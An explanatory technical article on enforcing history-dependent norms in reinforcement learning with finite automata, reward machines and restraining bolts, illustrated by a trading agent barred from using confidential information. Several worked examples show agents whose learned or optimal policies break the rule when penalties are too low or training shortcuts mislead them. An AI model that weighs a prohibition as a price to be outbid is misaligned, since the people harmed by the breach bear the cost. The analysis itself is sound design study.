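# Reward machines and restraining bolts for norms that depend on history

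## Rules that depend on what happened before

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it learns to prefer the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. Designers who want the agent to follow a rule can subtract reward whenever it breaks the rule. This is easy for a speed limit, because the agent's current speed shows whether it is breaking the limit. But under many other rules, whether an act is allowed depends on what happened earlier. A visitor may enter a restricted area only after someone has given permission, and a banker who has learned a client's secret may not trade on it until the secret is public. An agent that sees only the present moment cannot tell whether the act is allowed. Such rules are called non-Markovian norms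 because they violate the Markov property, the standard mathematical model's assumption that only the present state matters.

The usual solution is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads events as they happen and stores just enough of the past for the next act to be judged. Two designs apply such automata to learning agents. A reward machine is an automaton that outputs the reward. A restraining bolt, named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*, is a separate monitor with its own sensors that sends the agent extra reward along with the current state of the automaton. Both designs merge the automaton with the agent's decision problem, an idea from the 1990s.

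### The agent's decision problem

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states *S* and a set of actions *A*. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and the reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the agent's reward for that step. Later rewards are discounted by multiplying a reward *k* steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. The return is the discounted sum of all future rewards.

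A policy is the agent's way of choosing actions. In its simplest form, it assigns one action to each state. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every starting state. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Under this assumption, at least one optimal policy depends only on the present state, so an agent in a true MDP gains nothing from remembering how it got there.

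Usually the agent knows neither the probabilities nor the reward function and has to learn from experience. Q-learning, a classic method, keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each pair of state and action. The entry estimates the return from taking *a* in *s* and acting optimally afterwards. After every step the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

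Here *r* is the reward just received, the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in the next state, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a new one based on this step. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the table converges to the optimal values. The agent then picks the action with the highest entry in the row for its present state, so two situations that share a row get the same action regardless of what happened before.

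### A trader with a secret

Suppose a trading agent deals in one company's shares and, after receiving confidential information about the company, must not trade them until the company has published the information. The agent's state includes prices, its holdings and its current forecast of the price, but not where the forecast came from. On Monday the agent reads the company's public accounts and forecasts a rise. On Tuesday, with the same price and holdings, it reads a client's confidential file and forecasts the same rise. Its state is the same on both days, but buying the shares would break the rule only on Tuesday.

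Suppose also that forecasts from either source are equally good, so that prices later move in the same way. Then the world is still Markovian, and only whether the trade breaks the rule depends on the past.

Stating the rule exactly requires a vocabulary of events. Let *i* stand for "the agent receives confidential information about the company", *p* for "the company publishes it" and *t* for "the agent trades the shares". These are propositions, each true or false at a given step. The label of a step is the set of propositions that hold at it, so {i} labels a step on which the agent receives information and neither of the other events happens, and the empty label {} labels a step on which none of the three happens. Three propositions give eight possible labels. A labelling function turns what happens in the world into a label. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020)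 write it as a function L(s, a, s′) of the state before the action, the action and the state after it. In the example, *i* and *t* can be read off the agent's own actions, and a mark in the price feed shows *p*. In practice the labelling function is a sensor or a classifier, and it makes mistakes.

A trace is the sequence of labels from one run. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent on a grid that must visit a coffee machine and then an office. It steps left onto the machine, steps back, and goes down twice to reach the office. These four moves give five labels, {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}, because the starting position gets a label too. The trace leaves out the coordinates but still shows that the agent visited both places in the right order. Parac and colleagues require a labelling function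 to produce traces that keep enough of the history to determine the reward. If the trader's labels had no proposition for receiving information, no machine that reads them could enforce the rule.

### The rule as an automaton

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, reads a trace label by label. *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (Rabin and Scott, 1959) gave the definition still in use. A DFA has a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state, a table of moves δ that gives the next state for every state and input symbol, and a set of final states. It accepts a sequence if it is in a final state after reading the whole sequence. Its current state is its only record of the input.

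The inside-information rule needs three automaton states. The automaton starts in *free*, where the agent may trade. It is in *restricted* while the agent holds information that the market lacks, and it goes to *violated* when the agent breaks the rule.

| Automaton state | Label of the step | Next automaton state |
|---|---|---|
| free | contains *i* and *t* | violated |
| free | contains *i*, but neither *t* nor *p* | restricted |
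| free | any other | free |
| restricted | contains *t* | violated |
| restricted | contains *p* but not *t* | free |
| restricted | any other | restricted |
| violated | any | violated |

With *violated* as the only final state, the automaton accepts exactly the traces that contain a breach.

In the trace {i}, {}, {p}, {t}, the information arrives, nothing happens for one step, the company publishes, and the agent trades. The automaton moves from free to restricted, stays there during the empty step, returns to free when the company publishes, and remains there when the agent trades. If the last two labels are swapped, giving {i}, {}, {t}, {p}, the automaton is still in restricted when the agent trades. It then moves to violated and stays there even after the company publishes. Both traces contain the same four labels, so counting events could not distinguish them.

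Plain English leaves open what happens when two events fall on the same step, so whoever writes the automaton has to decide. In the trace {i}, {p, t} the agent trades on the step of publication, and the table sends the automaton to violated, because any label with *t* has that effect in restricted. One can defend this on the ground that other investors have not yet had time to read the news. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) treats this tie the same way. Its conditional prohibitions have the shape of the trader's rule, in which a condition starts the ban on an act and a deadline ends it, and the act is still a violation on the step of the deadline. Its definition differs from the table when condition and deadline coincide. After the label {i, p} the table leaves the agent free, on the view that news the agent gets at the moment of publication was never a secret.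 Under the 2021 definition only a deadline strictly later than the condition lifts the ban, so a trade on the next step would be a violation.

An automaton for the trader's rule needs at least three states. This follows from a theorem that Rabin and Scott credit to Anil Nerode. Two traces are equivalent if every possible continuation leads to the same verdict on both. A finite automaton can recognise a set of traces exactly when this relation sorts all traces into finitely many classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state per class. Each of its states therefore stands for all the histories whose differences no longer matter to the rule. For the trader, the empty trace and the trace {i} belong to different classes because the continuation {t} is harmless after the first and a breach after the second. The trace {i, t} differs from both because it already contains a breach.

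### Rewards that depend on the history

The next step is to attach reward to such verdicts. In 1996, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove's *Rewarding Behaviors* introduced the decision process with non-Markovian reward, or NMRDP. It has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an MDP, but its reward function takes the entire history so far as input. Their example is a robot that earns a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it earlier, perhaps within the last *k* steps.

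Nobody can write out such a reward function as a table, because there are infinitely many histories. Bacchus and colleagues instead specify it with a finite list of formulas, each with a number attached. The formulas are written in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. At every step, the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true of the history so far. They chose a logic that can describe only the past because, reasonably, they wanted to reward an agent for what has actually happened.

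Standard solution methods fail on an NMRDP because they assign a single value to each state, whereas here a state's value can depend on the history that led to it. In principle, one could search through policies that map whole histories to actions, but there are too many histories. With ten states and three actions, a ten-step run from a fixed start can unfold in about 590 trillion ways.

A numerical version of the trader example shows what goes wrong when Q-learning runs on the agent's own states. Let *s* be the state in which the agent holds no shares and forecasts a rise. Buying in *s* earns 10 and ends the episode. If the agent waits, the company publishes on that step, the price immediately reflects most of the news, and the agent can then buy lawfully for a gain of only 4. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 3.6. A breach incurs a penalty *c*. Suppose half of all episodes reach *s* through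 a confidential file and half through public accounts.

The table has only one row for *s*, so its entry for buying converges to the average over both kinds of episode, 10 − c/2. The agent compares this with 3.6, the value of waiting. If *c* is above 12.8, it always waits and forgoes every lawful purchase in *s*. If *c* is below 12.8, it always buys, and half of its purchases are breaches. No penalty makes it buy in the lawful case and wait in the unlawful one.

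### The product MDP

The missing piece of history can be added to the state. For a single simple rule, it is sensible to do this by hand, with an extra field for the origin of the forecast. In general, Bacchus and colleagues observe that choosing good extra fields takes "considerable cleverness", especially if the enlarged set of states is to stay small. Storing the complete history would always work over a limited number of steps, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of steps. Their algorithm derives the extra information from the reward formulas and attaches to each state a formula that summarizes the relevant past.

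Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, do the same with automata. They translate each reward formula into a DFA and run it alongside the MDP. The result is the product MDP. Its states are pairs ⟨s, q⟩ of an ordinary state and an automaton state, and its actions are the old ones. For a single automaton with the labelling function L, the transition probabilities are

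P′(⟨s′, q′⟩ | ⟨s, q⟩, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The world moves exactly as before, and the automaton follows along without any randomness of its own. The reward for the step is the ordinary reward R(s, a, s′) plus the number attached to the formula whenever *q′* is a final state. For the trader that number is −c and the final state is *violated*. Everything the reward depends on is now in the present pair, the action and the next pair, so the reward is Markovian again. (Papers differ on what the automaton reads. In Brafman and colleagues it reads the state that the agent is leaving, and in De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, the state that the agent enters. Timing conventions like the one about trades on the day of publication have to allow for this.)

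In the example the row for *s* splits in two. With a penalty of 100 the optimal values are these:

| State of the product | Buy now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨s, free⟩ | 10 | 3.6 |
| ⟨s, restricted⟩ | −90 | 3.6 |

With the automaton state, the agent buys on Monday and waits on Tuesday. Its expected return over both kinds of episode is 6.8, against 3.6 for the best policy without the automaton state. The penalty can also be smaller, because any penalty above 6.4 makes waiting the better choice in ⟨s, restricted⟩. For penalties between 6.4 and 12.8, the agent with the automaton state follows the rule, while the agent without it buys on inside information at every opportunity.

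### Why nothing is lost in the translation

Bacchus and colleagues set out conditions under which an enlarged MDP is equivalent to the original NMRDP, and Brafman and colleagues proved that the product with automata meets them. The conditions require two maps. One takes an ordinary state to its starting version in the product, here by adding *free*, and the other takes a pair back to its ordinary state by dropping the automaton state. Applying the first map and then the second must return the original state. Whenever the original process can move from one state to another, each version of the earlier state must have exactly one successor that is a version of the later state, reached with the same probability. A run in the original process must also earn the same rewards as the matching run in the product, provided that the product run begins in a starting version. The product meets these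 conditions because δ is a function, so *q* and the label determine a single *q′*.

Policies can therefore be transferred between the two problems. A policy for the product chooses an action from ⟨s, q⟩. To follow it in the original problem, the agent runs the automaton over the history to find q, then looks up the action for the pair. Matching runs have equal probabilities and equal rewards, so the expected return is the same, and an optimal policy for the product is optimal for the original. The agent only has to keep track of one automaton state and update it at each step, so nobody has to write out the policy over histories.

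De Giacomo and colleagues also state the converse, that every policy for the original problem has an equivalent in the product. A policy over histories may depend on details that the automaton doesn't record, such as whether the secret arrived on a Monday or a Friday. The agent can still follow such a policy in the product by remembering the whole sequence of pairs, and its return is the same. But because the product is an ordinary MDP, some policy that depends only on the present state does at least as well as any that uses more memory. The unrecorded details therefore cannot raise the best achievable return, and all the trader needs to remember about the past is which of its three states the automaton is in.

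A learning agent does not have to know the transition probabilities, and nobody has to build the product explicitly. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that Q-learning does not apply to the NMRDP itself but does apply to the product. The agent only needs to receive the automaton state together with its ordinary state. Q-learning's usual convergence guarantee then holds for the larger table.

However, the theorem concerns optimal return, and an optimal policy may still break the rule. With a penalty of 5, buying in ⟨s, restricted⟩ is worth 5 and waiting is worth 3.6, so the optimal agent in the product trades on inside information. The product state records that the ban is in force, but the penalty is too small to deter the agent. The automaton makes it possible to penalize a breach correctly, but it does not determine how large the penalty should be.

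### Several rules, and what a breach costs afterwards

An agent usually has to follow more than one rule. Brafman and colleagues run one automaton per formula, so that a state of the product becomes ⟨s, q₁, …, qₘ⟩. The trader needs two automata if it holds two separate secrets about the same company, because a single three-state automaton returns to *free* when the company publishes either of them. Two automata, each with its own propositions for receipt and publication, keep the ban in place until the company has published both secrets. Adding a rule adds one automaton and leaves the others unchanged. Brafman and colleagues also show that if every automaton is as small as possible, the combined one is too, as long as it keeps track of which rule each final state belongs to.

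Twenty companies with one secret each, however, give 3²⁰ combinations, about 3.5 billion, for every ordinary state. Most of these may never occur in practice, and methods that generate states only as they reach them can avoid generating those that don't. Even a single rule can require many summaries of the past. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of a reward that depends on whether some condition held exactly *n* steps ago. Tracking it requires a record of the last *n* steps, and hence 2ⁿ summaries.

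The design of the trader's automaton also determines how often a breach is penalized, which the short episodes above did not show. Because no label leads out of *violated*, the statement "a breach has occurred" stays true for the rest of the run, and a penalty attached to it applies again at every step. In an endless run with γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 adds up to 1,000. Bacchus and colleagues draw the same distinction for goals, between a reward at the first moment of success and a reward at every moment from then on. To penalize the trader once, one can add a fourth automaton state for "violated earlier" and leave it out of the final states, or attach the penalty to the move into *violated*, as a reward machine does. But the agent can then go on trading on the same secret without further penalty. If every forbidden trade is to count, the automaton has to return to *restricted* after a breach,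 and the penalty has to be attached to the trade itself.

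## Reward machines: a rule written into the reward

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the reward machine, an automaton that outputs a reward with each label it reads. In most learning methods, the agent receives a reward after it acts but never sees the rule that produced it. A programmer wrote that rule, so there is little reason to hide it from the agent. Earlier designs attached reward only to an automaton's final states. Toro Icarte and colleagues allowed a different reward on every move and gave the learning algorithm the full table of moves so that it could learn faster.

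### The definition

Toro Icarte and colleagues refined the definition in *Reward Machines*, which appeared in a journal in 2022. There a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩ over a set of propositions:

- U is a finite set of automaton states, and u₀ is the initial one.
- F is a set of terminal states, separate from U. The episode ends when the machine enters one. F is empty for tasks that never end.
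- δᵤ, the state-transition function, gives the next automaton state for every automaton state in U and every label.
- δᵣ determines the reward.

The machine comes in two forms, which differ only in δᵣ. In a simple reward machine, δᵣ(u, σ) is a number for each automaton state *u* and label σ. In the general form, δᵣ(u) is a reward function that takes the state before the action, the action and the state after it, and returns a number. The general form is needed when the reward depends on details that the label leaves out, such as how much force a robot applies to its joints. The simple form is a special case of the general form, because the labelling function computes the label from the same three inputs.

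The 2018 definition had no terminal states, and its δᵣ was a reward-transition function, which attached the reward to a pair of old and new automaton states. Some work still attaches plain numbers to such pairs. For example, *RM-VLM* (2026) does so in building reward machines from task descriptions in ordinary language. Numbers on pairs can fail to distinguish a violation from permitted behavior. Suppose the trader's machine stays in *restricted* after a forbidden trade, so that it can penalize the next one too. The forbidden trade and a day of waiting then both lead from *restricted* to *restricted* and must get the same number. The machine can penalize only the trade if the numbers are attached to labels instead.

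The standard example is a robot in an office laid out as a grid, which has to bring coffee to a desk without stepping on the decorations on the floor. Its reward machine has one automaton state for "no coffee yet" and one for "carrying coffee". Delivering the coffee leads to a terminal state with a reward of 1, and stepping on a decoration leads to a terminal state with a reward of 0. The machine contains no penalty, but a robot that steps on a decoration loses the chance to earn the 1, and this deters it.

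### The trader's machine and its penalty

The inside-information rule needs no new automaton states. U contains *free* and *restricted*, u₀ is *free*, F contains *violated*, and the moves are those of the earlier automaton. A simple reward machine outputs −c on every move into *violated* and 0 on every other move, and the trading profit R(s, a, s′) is added from outside. In the general form the machine can output both together. For *restricted* the reward function is

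δᵣ(restricted)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − c if the label L(s, a, s′) contains *t*, and R(s, a, s′) otherwise.

The state *free* works the same way, except that the penalty applies only if the label contains both *i* and *t*, because the agent then trades on the same step it receives the information.

Because *violated* is terminal, the agent receives the penalty only once. But ending the episode also deprives the agent of any net gain it could still have made, or spares it any net loss. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the second effect. An agent receives a penalty of 1 for every step until it reaches either a goal two steps away or an unsafe state one step away. If the penalty for the step into the unsafe state is also only 1, the best policy is to go straight there, because that ends the penalties soonest. That penalty must be above 2 for the goal to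 be the better choice.

To keep this effect out of the trader's calculation, suppose that each episode ends after one purchase, lawful or not. Buying now on inside information gains 10. If the agent waits until the company has published, it can buy lawfully five steps later, but the gain falls to 6 because the price already reflects part of the news. With a discount factor of 0.95, the lawful gain is worth 0.95⁵ × 6 ≈ 4.64 now. The breach is worth 10 − *c*, so the agent complies only if *c* is above 10 − 4.64 = 5.36. With a penalty of 6, for example, buying now is worth 4 and waiting is worth 4.64, so the optimal policy is to wait.

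### One step of experience for every automaton state

Ordinary Q-learning on the product MDP would discover this penalty only by trading while restricted. The 2018 paper's method, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), avoids that. It keeps a separate table Qᵤ for every automaton state *u*. After each step, in which the agent took action *a* in state *s* and arrived in *s′*, it updates all the tables. For each *u*, the algorithm looks up which automaton state *u′* the machine would have entered from *u* on this label, and which reward *rᵤ* the agent would have received. It then makes the usual correction:

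Qᵤ(s, a) ← Qᵤ(s, a) + α [ rᵤ + γ max Qᵤ′(s′, a′) − Qᵤ(s, a) ]

If *u′* or *s′* is terminal, the term with the maximum drops out. The agent still chooses its actions from the table for its actual automaton state.

In 2022 Toro Icarte and colleagues recast QRM as counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After each step, CRM writes one record per automaton state, one real and the rest synthetic, and gives them all to an ordinary learning method. CRM and QRM make identical updates when they use tables. When they use neural networks, QRM trains a separate network for each automaton state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the automaton state as an extra input. CRM is also much easier to add to existing software because it only adds records to the memory from which the network learns.

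For the trader, suppose the agent uses public accounts to forecast a rise in the shares and buys them while *free*. The label is {t} and the profit is 10, so the real record shows a reward of 10 for buying in ⟨s, free⟩. From *restricted*, the same label leads to *violated* with a penalty of 6, so the synthetic record shows a reward of 4 for buying in ⟨s, restricted⟩, after which the episode ends. With a learning rate of 0.5 and an initial entry of 0, three such lawful purchases move the entry for the forbidden purchase to 2, then 3, then 3.5, so the agent approaches the correct value of 4 without ever making that purchase.

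The agent can still commit a breach during training. In the experiments, the agents took a random action one time in ten to keep exploring. A trader with two actions, buy and wait, would buy at random on 5% of its steps. Over a ban of five steps, the chance of at least one accidental breach is about 23%. But the designer can switch off random purchases whenever the machine is in *restricted*. Q-learning needs to keep updating every entry indefinitely, and lawful purchases in the same ordinary states can provide the updates for the entries for forbidden purchases.

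### When a synthetic experience misleads

The synthetic records are accurate only if the environment would have responded the same way in the other automaton state. This holds by definition for an ordinary reward machine, which changes the reward but not the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). Toro Icarte and colleagues use this fact to prove that Q-learning's convergence guarantee also holds for tabular CRM.

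The proof fails if the agent does not see everything that matters. As *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) points out, an experience may then be common in one automaton state and impossible in another, and copying it across biases the estimates. The trader could easily face this problem, because confidential files often concern news that the company is about to publish, which makes publication likelier during a ban than on an ordinary day. In an extreme case, the company never publishes on ordinary days, and copying the experience of waiting on those days into *restricted* makes the ban look endless. Waiting then seems to lead only to a later breach, worth at most 0.95 × 4 = 3.8, so buying at once, which is worth 4, looks better. The penalty of 6 is high enough, but the copied experience makes it look too low. Real experience of bans would pull the estimate for waiting back up, but it would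 have to outweigh the copies.

One remedy is to copy only between automaton states in which the world behaves alike. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) restrict copying this way in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, which studies tasks where a certain sequence of events permanently changes how the world responds. With the correct automaton given in advance, this restricted copying raised the average return over the first 100,000 training steps by 3.4 points in a simulated gene therapy and by 16.2 points in a simulated traffic system. Final returns were about 84 and 64 without copying, and both rose by 2.3 points with it. Much of the difference between the two tasks in early learning comes from how many automaton states could share an experience. Each step updated an average of 2.3 states in the gene therapy and 5.7 in the traffic system. The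 trader has only two non-terminal automaton states, so each step yields just one synthetic record.

With many rules, however, there are soon too many combined automaton states to update them all. For such cases the 2018 paper suggests updating a random selection at each step. *Do It for HER* (2026) combines this copying with hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at whatever the agent did reach. *About Time* (2025) adds clocks to the machine, which would suit a trading ban that lapses after a fixed number of days. Its synthetic records vary the clock readings as well as the automaton state, but only within a few units of the real reading, because a wider range would produce too many records.

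### Learning one move at a time

Hierarchical learning for reward machines (HRM) also uses the machine's structure to divide the task. The agent learns a small policy, called an option, for each move from one automaton state to another, and a higher-level policy chooses which option to follow next. If the robot has to bring both coffee and mail, one option fetches the coffee first and another fetches the mail first, and the higher-level policy can pick the option for whichever item is closer. An option receives the machine's ordinary reward, plus a bonus r⁺ when it achieves its own move or an adjustment r⁻ when it causes a different one. The option ends as soon as the automaton state changes.

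HRM often learns quickly, but it can settle on a suboptimal policy, even with tabular learning, because each option is trained without regard to what happens after it ends. For example, the option for fetching coffee goes to the nearest machine, even when using one slightly further away would make the whole trip to the desk shorter.

For a prohibition, this short-sightedness can turn compliance into a breach. The trader's option for getting from *restricted* back to *free* shows how, with r⁺ set to 1 and r⁻ to 0 as in the experiments. The lawful profit of 6 comes after the option ends, so the option's estimates leave it out. The company publishes one step before the lawful purchase, so the bonus for waiting is worth 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81. With a penalty of 6, a forbidden purchase is worth 4, so the option learns to buy instead of waiting for publication. The penalty would have to exceed 9.19 to prevent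 this, although 5.36 is enough for an optimal agent. Leaving out options that aim at bad terminal states, as Toro Icarte and colleagues did, would not help here, because the remaining option can still choose any action.

### Extra reward for progress

Their last method, automatic reward shaping, gives the agent small rewards along the way. It builds on a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that one can assign a number Φ, called a potential, to every state and add γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to each reward without changing the optimal policies. To find suitable potentials, the algorithm treats the reward machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can pick any label. It computes the best achievable return from each automaton state and uses the negative of that return as the potential. This works only for simple reward machines, because the calculation ignores the states and actions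 of the world.

In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, the best return is 0.9 before the robot has the coffee and 1 afterwards. The potentials are therefore −0.9 and −1, and terminal states have potential 0. Each uneventful step brings an extra 0.09 before the coffee and 0.1 after it, which encourages the robot to fetch the coffee. But stepping on a decoration brings 0.9 or 1, because it leads to a terminal state. These extra rewards do not change which policy is best, since a robot that wanders forever without coffee collects 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9, the same as one that breaks a decoration at once. Early in training, however, the robot receives an immediate reward for breaking things and has not yet learned the value of the alternatives.

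The method adds nothing to the trader's simple machine. The machine outputs only penalties and zeros, so the best achievable return from both *free* and *restricted* is 0, and all the potentials are 0. This kind of shaping rewards progress towards a goal, which a plain prohibition doesn't have.

### The first experiments

The 2018 experiments compared QRM with Q-learning on the product MDP and with two hierarchical methods, one of which used the machine to discard useless options. In the office, agents learned four tasks over 50,000 steps, in 30 independent trials. QRM soon solved all four optimally, the hierarchical methods settled on inferior policies, and plain Q-learning had not found an optimal policy by the end. The ranking was similar in a grid modelled on Minecraft, where ten tasks required the agent to gather materials and make objects. In the third setting, the agent had to touch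 moving balls in a prescribed order. Because the balls' positions and speeds are continuous, neural networks replaced the tables and the convergence guarantee no longer applied, but QRM still did clearly better than the other methods.

The 2022 paper repeated these settings with CRM and HRM and added a simulated running robot with six joints. Both methods beat learning on the product alone in every experiment. CRM reached the best final policies in all but one, though HRM often learned faster at first. When the robot had to run back and forth between two points, CRM averaged nine laps in 1,000 steps and HRM about six, because HRM ran at full speed up to each point and overshot it. HRM did better in the one exception, where the robot had to run once past several markers to a distant one and got a large reward only at the end. HRM finished in under 90 steps, while CRM was unreliable and needed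 120 even in its better runs. Shaping helped CRM and Q-learning in the grids but not in the continuous settings.

These gains are in the number of steps the agent has to take in the world. The computation took longer:

| Setting | Product MDP alone | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Minecraft grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
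| Moving balls, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |

The experiments provide good evidence that an agent learns faster when it can use the structure of its reward, but less evidence about rule-following. Some tasks included prohibitions, such as the one on breaking decorations, but the papers measured reward rather than the number of breaches. In the office task, a breach ended the episode without reward. No agent faced a choice in which breaking a rule would bring more reward than following it.

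### A penalty is a price

The trader does face that choice, and its calculation generalizes easily. If the breach gains *g* now and the lawful alternative gains *h* after *k* steps, compliance requires

c > g − γᵏh.

Nothing in this formula refers to how serious the breach is. It contains only the agent's gains, the delay and the discount factor, and a change in any of them changes the penalty needed:

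| Situation | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| Original example | 5.36 |
| Lawful purchase possible only after 20 steps | 7.85 |
| Discount factor 0.99 instead of 0.95 | 4.29 |
| Twice as many shares, so gains of 20 and 12 | 10.71 |
| No lawful gain left after publication | 10 |

The agent therefore breaks the rule whenever the illegal gain exceeds the penalty plus the value of the lawful alternative. With *c* fixed at 6 and the lawful alternative still worth 4.64, the agent obeys as long as the illegal gain is below 10.64. It trades only on the most valuable secrets, where the rule matters most. The general form of the reward machine can partly fix this, because its output can depend on the details of the trade. It could subtract the entire profit of a forbidden purchase, however large. But the profit must be known at the step of the purchase, and in practice it may not be known until the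 agent sells.

If the machine imposed the penalty only five steps after the breach, discounting would shrink it, so it would have to exceed 6.92 instead of 5.36. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) deals with a related delay, in which an action makes an unsafe state unavoidable some steps before the agent reaches it. The penalty there must be large enough that a safe future with the lowest possible reward at every step is still worth more than the unsafe one.

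A designer who does not know the gains in advance can set the penalty for the worst case. Nangue Tasse and colleagues propose a formula for tasks without discounting. If ordinary rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the reward for entering an unsafe state should be below the smaller of R_min and (R_min − R_max) × D / C. D is the longest expected time until an episode ends, and C measures how much the agent's choices affect whether it ends up safe. C is 1 if actions have certain outcomes and falls towards 0 as safety depends more on chance. For the trader, with rewards between 0 and 10, at most six steps and certain outcomes, the reward must be below −60 to satisfy the formula. Any reward below 6 would be enough in this example without discounting, since the lawful purchase earns 6. The formula gives a much lower limit because it has to work for every possible assignment of rewards between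 R_min and R_max. However, larger penalties slowed learning in their experiments on a grid with lava.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses knowledge of the task to set a tighter penalty. In its simulated communities, an agent earns 10 for each of two goals, loses 0.1 per step for up to 100 steps, and loses 20 for a breach. Compared with a lawful route to the same goals, a breach can save at most 10 in step penalties, so it always lowers the agent's total reward. This assumes that a lawful route exists. If there were none, an agent that stood still for 100 steps would score −10, while one that broke the norm once and reached both goals in 20 steps would score −2.

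High penalties can also discourage lawful activity. *RLVP* (2026) warns that the penalty must not become the main thing the agent learns from, because an agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing. The reward for completing the task has to keep the agent active, and the penalty should apply to specific forbidden acts rather than to a lack of progress. The trader's machine applies its penalty this way, since it penalizes trades and never waiting. Whether the reward keeps the agent trading depends on whether the agent finds enough lawful profits early in training.

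Some designers intend an agent to break rules in some situations, and they set penalties so that it can choose the least bad breach. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) describes a self-driving car that incurs one point for exceeding the speed limit by less than 10 miles per hour and three points for exceeding it by 20 or more. If no plan obeys every rule and the goal is important enough, the car can choose the plan with the fewest points.

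If no profit should ever justify a breach, the penalty has to be kept separate from the profit. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a method by Neufeld in which the agent keeps one table for expected reward and another for expected violations. The agent first selects the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the most profitable of these. A trader built this way would wait for publication whether the secret was worth 10 or 10,000. It would also give up any lawful profit to avoid even a slight increase in the risk of a breach.

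## The restraining bolt: a separate monitor with its own sensors

Anyone who writes a reward machine needs access to the agent's design, because the labelling function computes each label from the agent's states and actions. The people who make the rules often lack that access. For example, a bank may buy a trading program from another company, and its compliance department may want to stop the program from using clients' secrets. The department has a log of who opened which file, but it does not know how the program represents prices and forecasts. De Giacomo and colleagues designed the restraining bolt for such cases. The rule-makers can attach a monitor with its own sensors without knowing how the agent works internally, and the agent learns to respect the rule from extra reward and one additional input.

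### Two descriptions of the same world

In the formal set-up, neither the agent nor the bolt observes the full state of the world. The agent's sensors extract some features of it, which make up the agent's state *s*. The bolt's sensors extract a separate set of propositions, which De Giacomo and colleagues call fluents because their truth can change over time. The fluents that hold at a step form the label ℓ. The bolt consists of the set of possible labels and a list of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ). Each φᵢ is a formula about sequences of labels, written in a temporal logic for finite traces (LTLf or LDLf), and rᵢ is the reward for satisfying it.

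Before training, the designer translates every formula into its smallest DFA. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The agent takes an action *a*, and the world changes.
2. The agent's sensors deliver the new state s′, and the bolt's sensors deliver the new label ℓ′.
3. Each automaton moves from its state qᵢ to δᵢ(qᵢ, ℓ′).
4. The bolt sends the agent the new automaton states and the sum of all rᵢ whose automata are now in a final state. The agent adds this sum to its ordinary reward R(s, a, s′).

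The agent never receives the label. In *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2020) point out that the agent needs only one extra variable, such as an integer that encodes the automaton states, and that the same variable works with any bolt. Without it, the agent would again have a single row for Monday and Tuesday, so it could not act differently at different stages of the rule.

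For the trader, the bolt's sensors are the file log, the news feed and the broker's record of orders, which supply *i*, *p* and *t*. The bolt needs only one pair, consisting of a formula that is true on the step of a forbidden trade and the number −c. When the agent opens a confidential file, it receives the code for *restricted*. It doesn't have to know what the code means, because it learns from experience that purchases under this code bring *c* less reward.

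Designers don't have to specify how the agent's description of the world relates to the bolt's, because the same events change both. Opening a file, for example, changes both the agent's forecast and the log. Designers can therefore put one bolt on several different agents, or give one agent several bolts in succession.

### What a black-box agent gives up

De Giacomo and colleagues name this modularity as the main difference from earlier work by Toro Icarte and colleagues, in which the agent evaluates the formula itself. But the separation also rules out most of the techniques that speed up learning with reward machines. Counterfactual experiences need both the label of the step and the full table of moves, and a black-box agent has neither. The trader with a reward machine learned the value of a forbidden purchase from three lawful ones, but with a bolt, lawful purchases don't change that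 estimate, and the agent discovers the penalty only by incurring it. Hierarchical learning is also unavailable because it trains one small policy for each move of the automaton and so needs a list of the moves.

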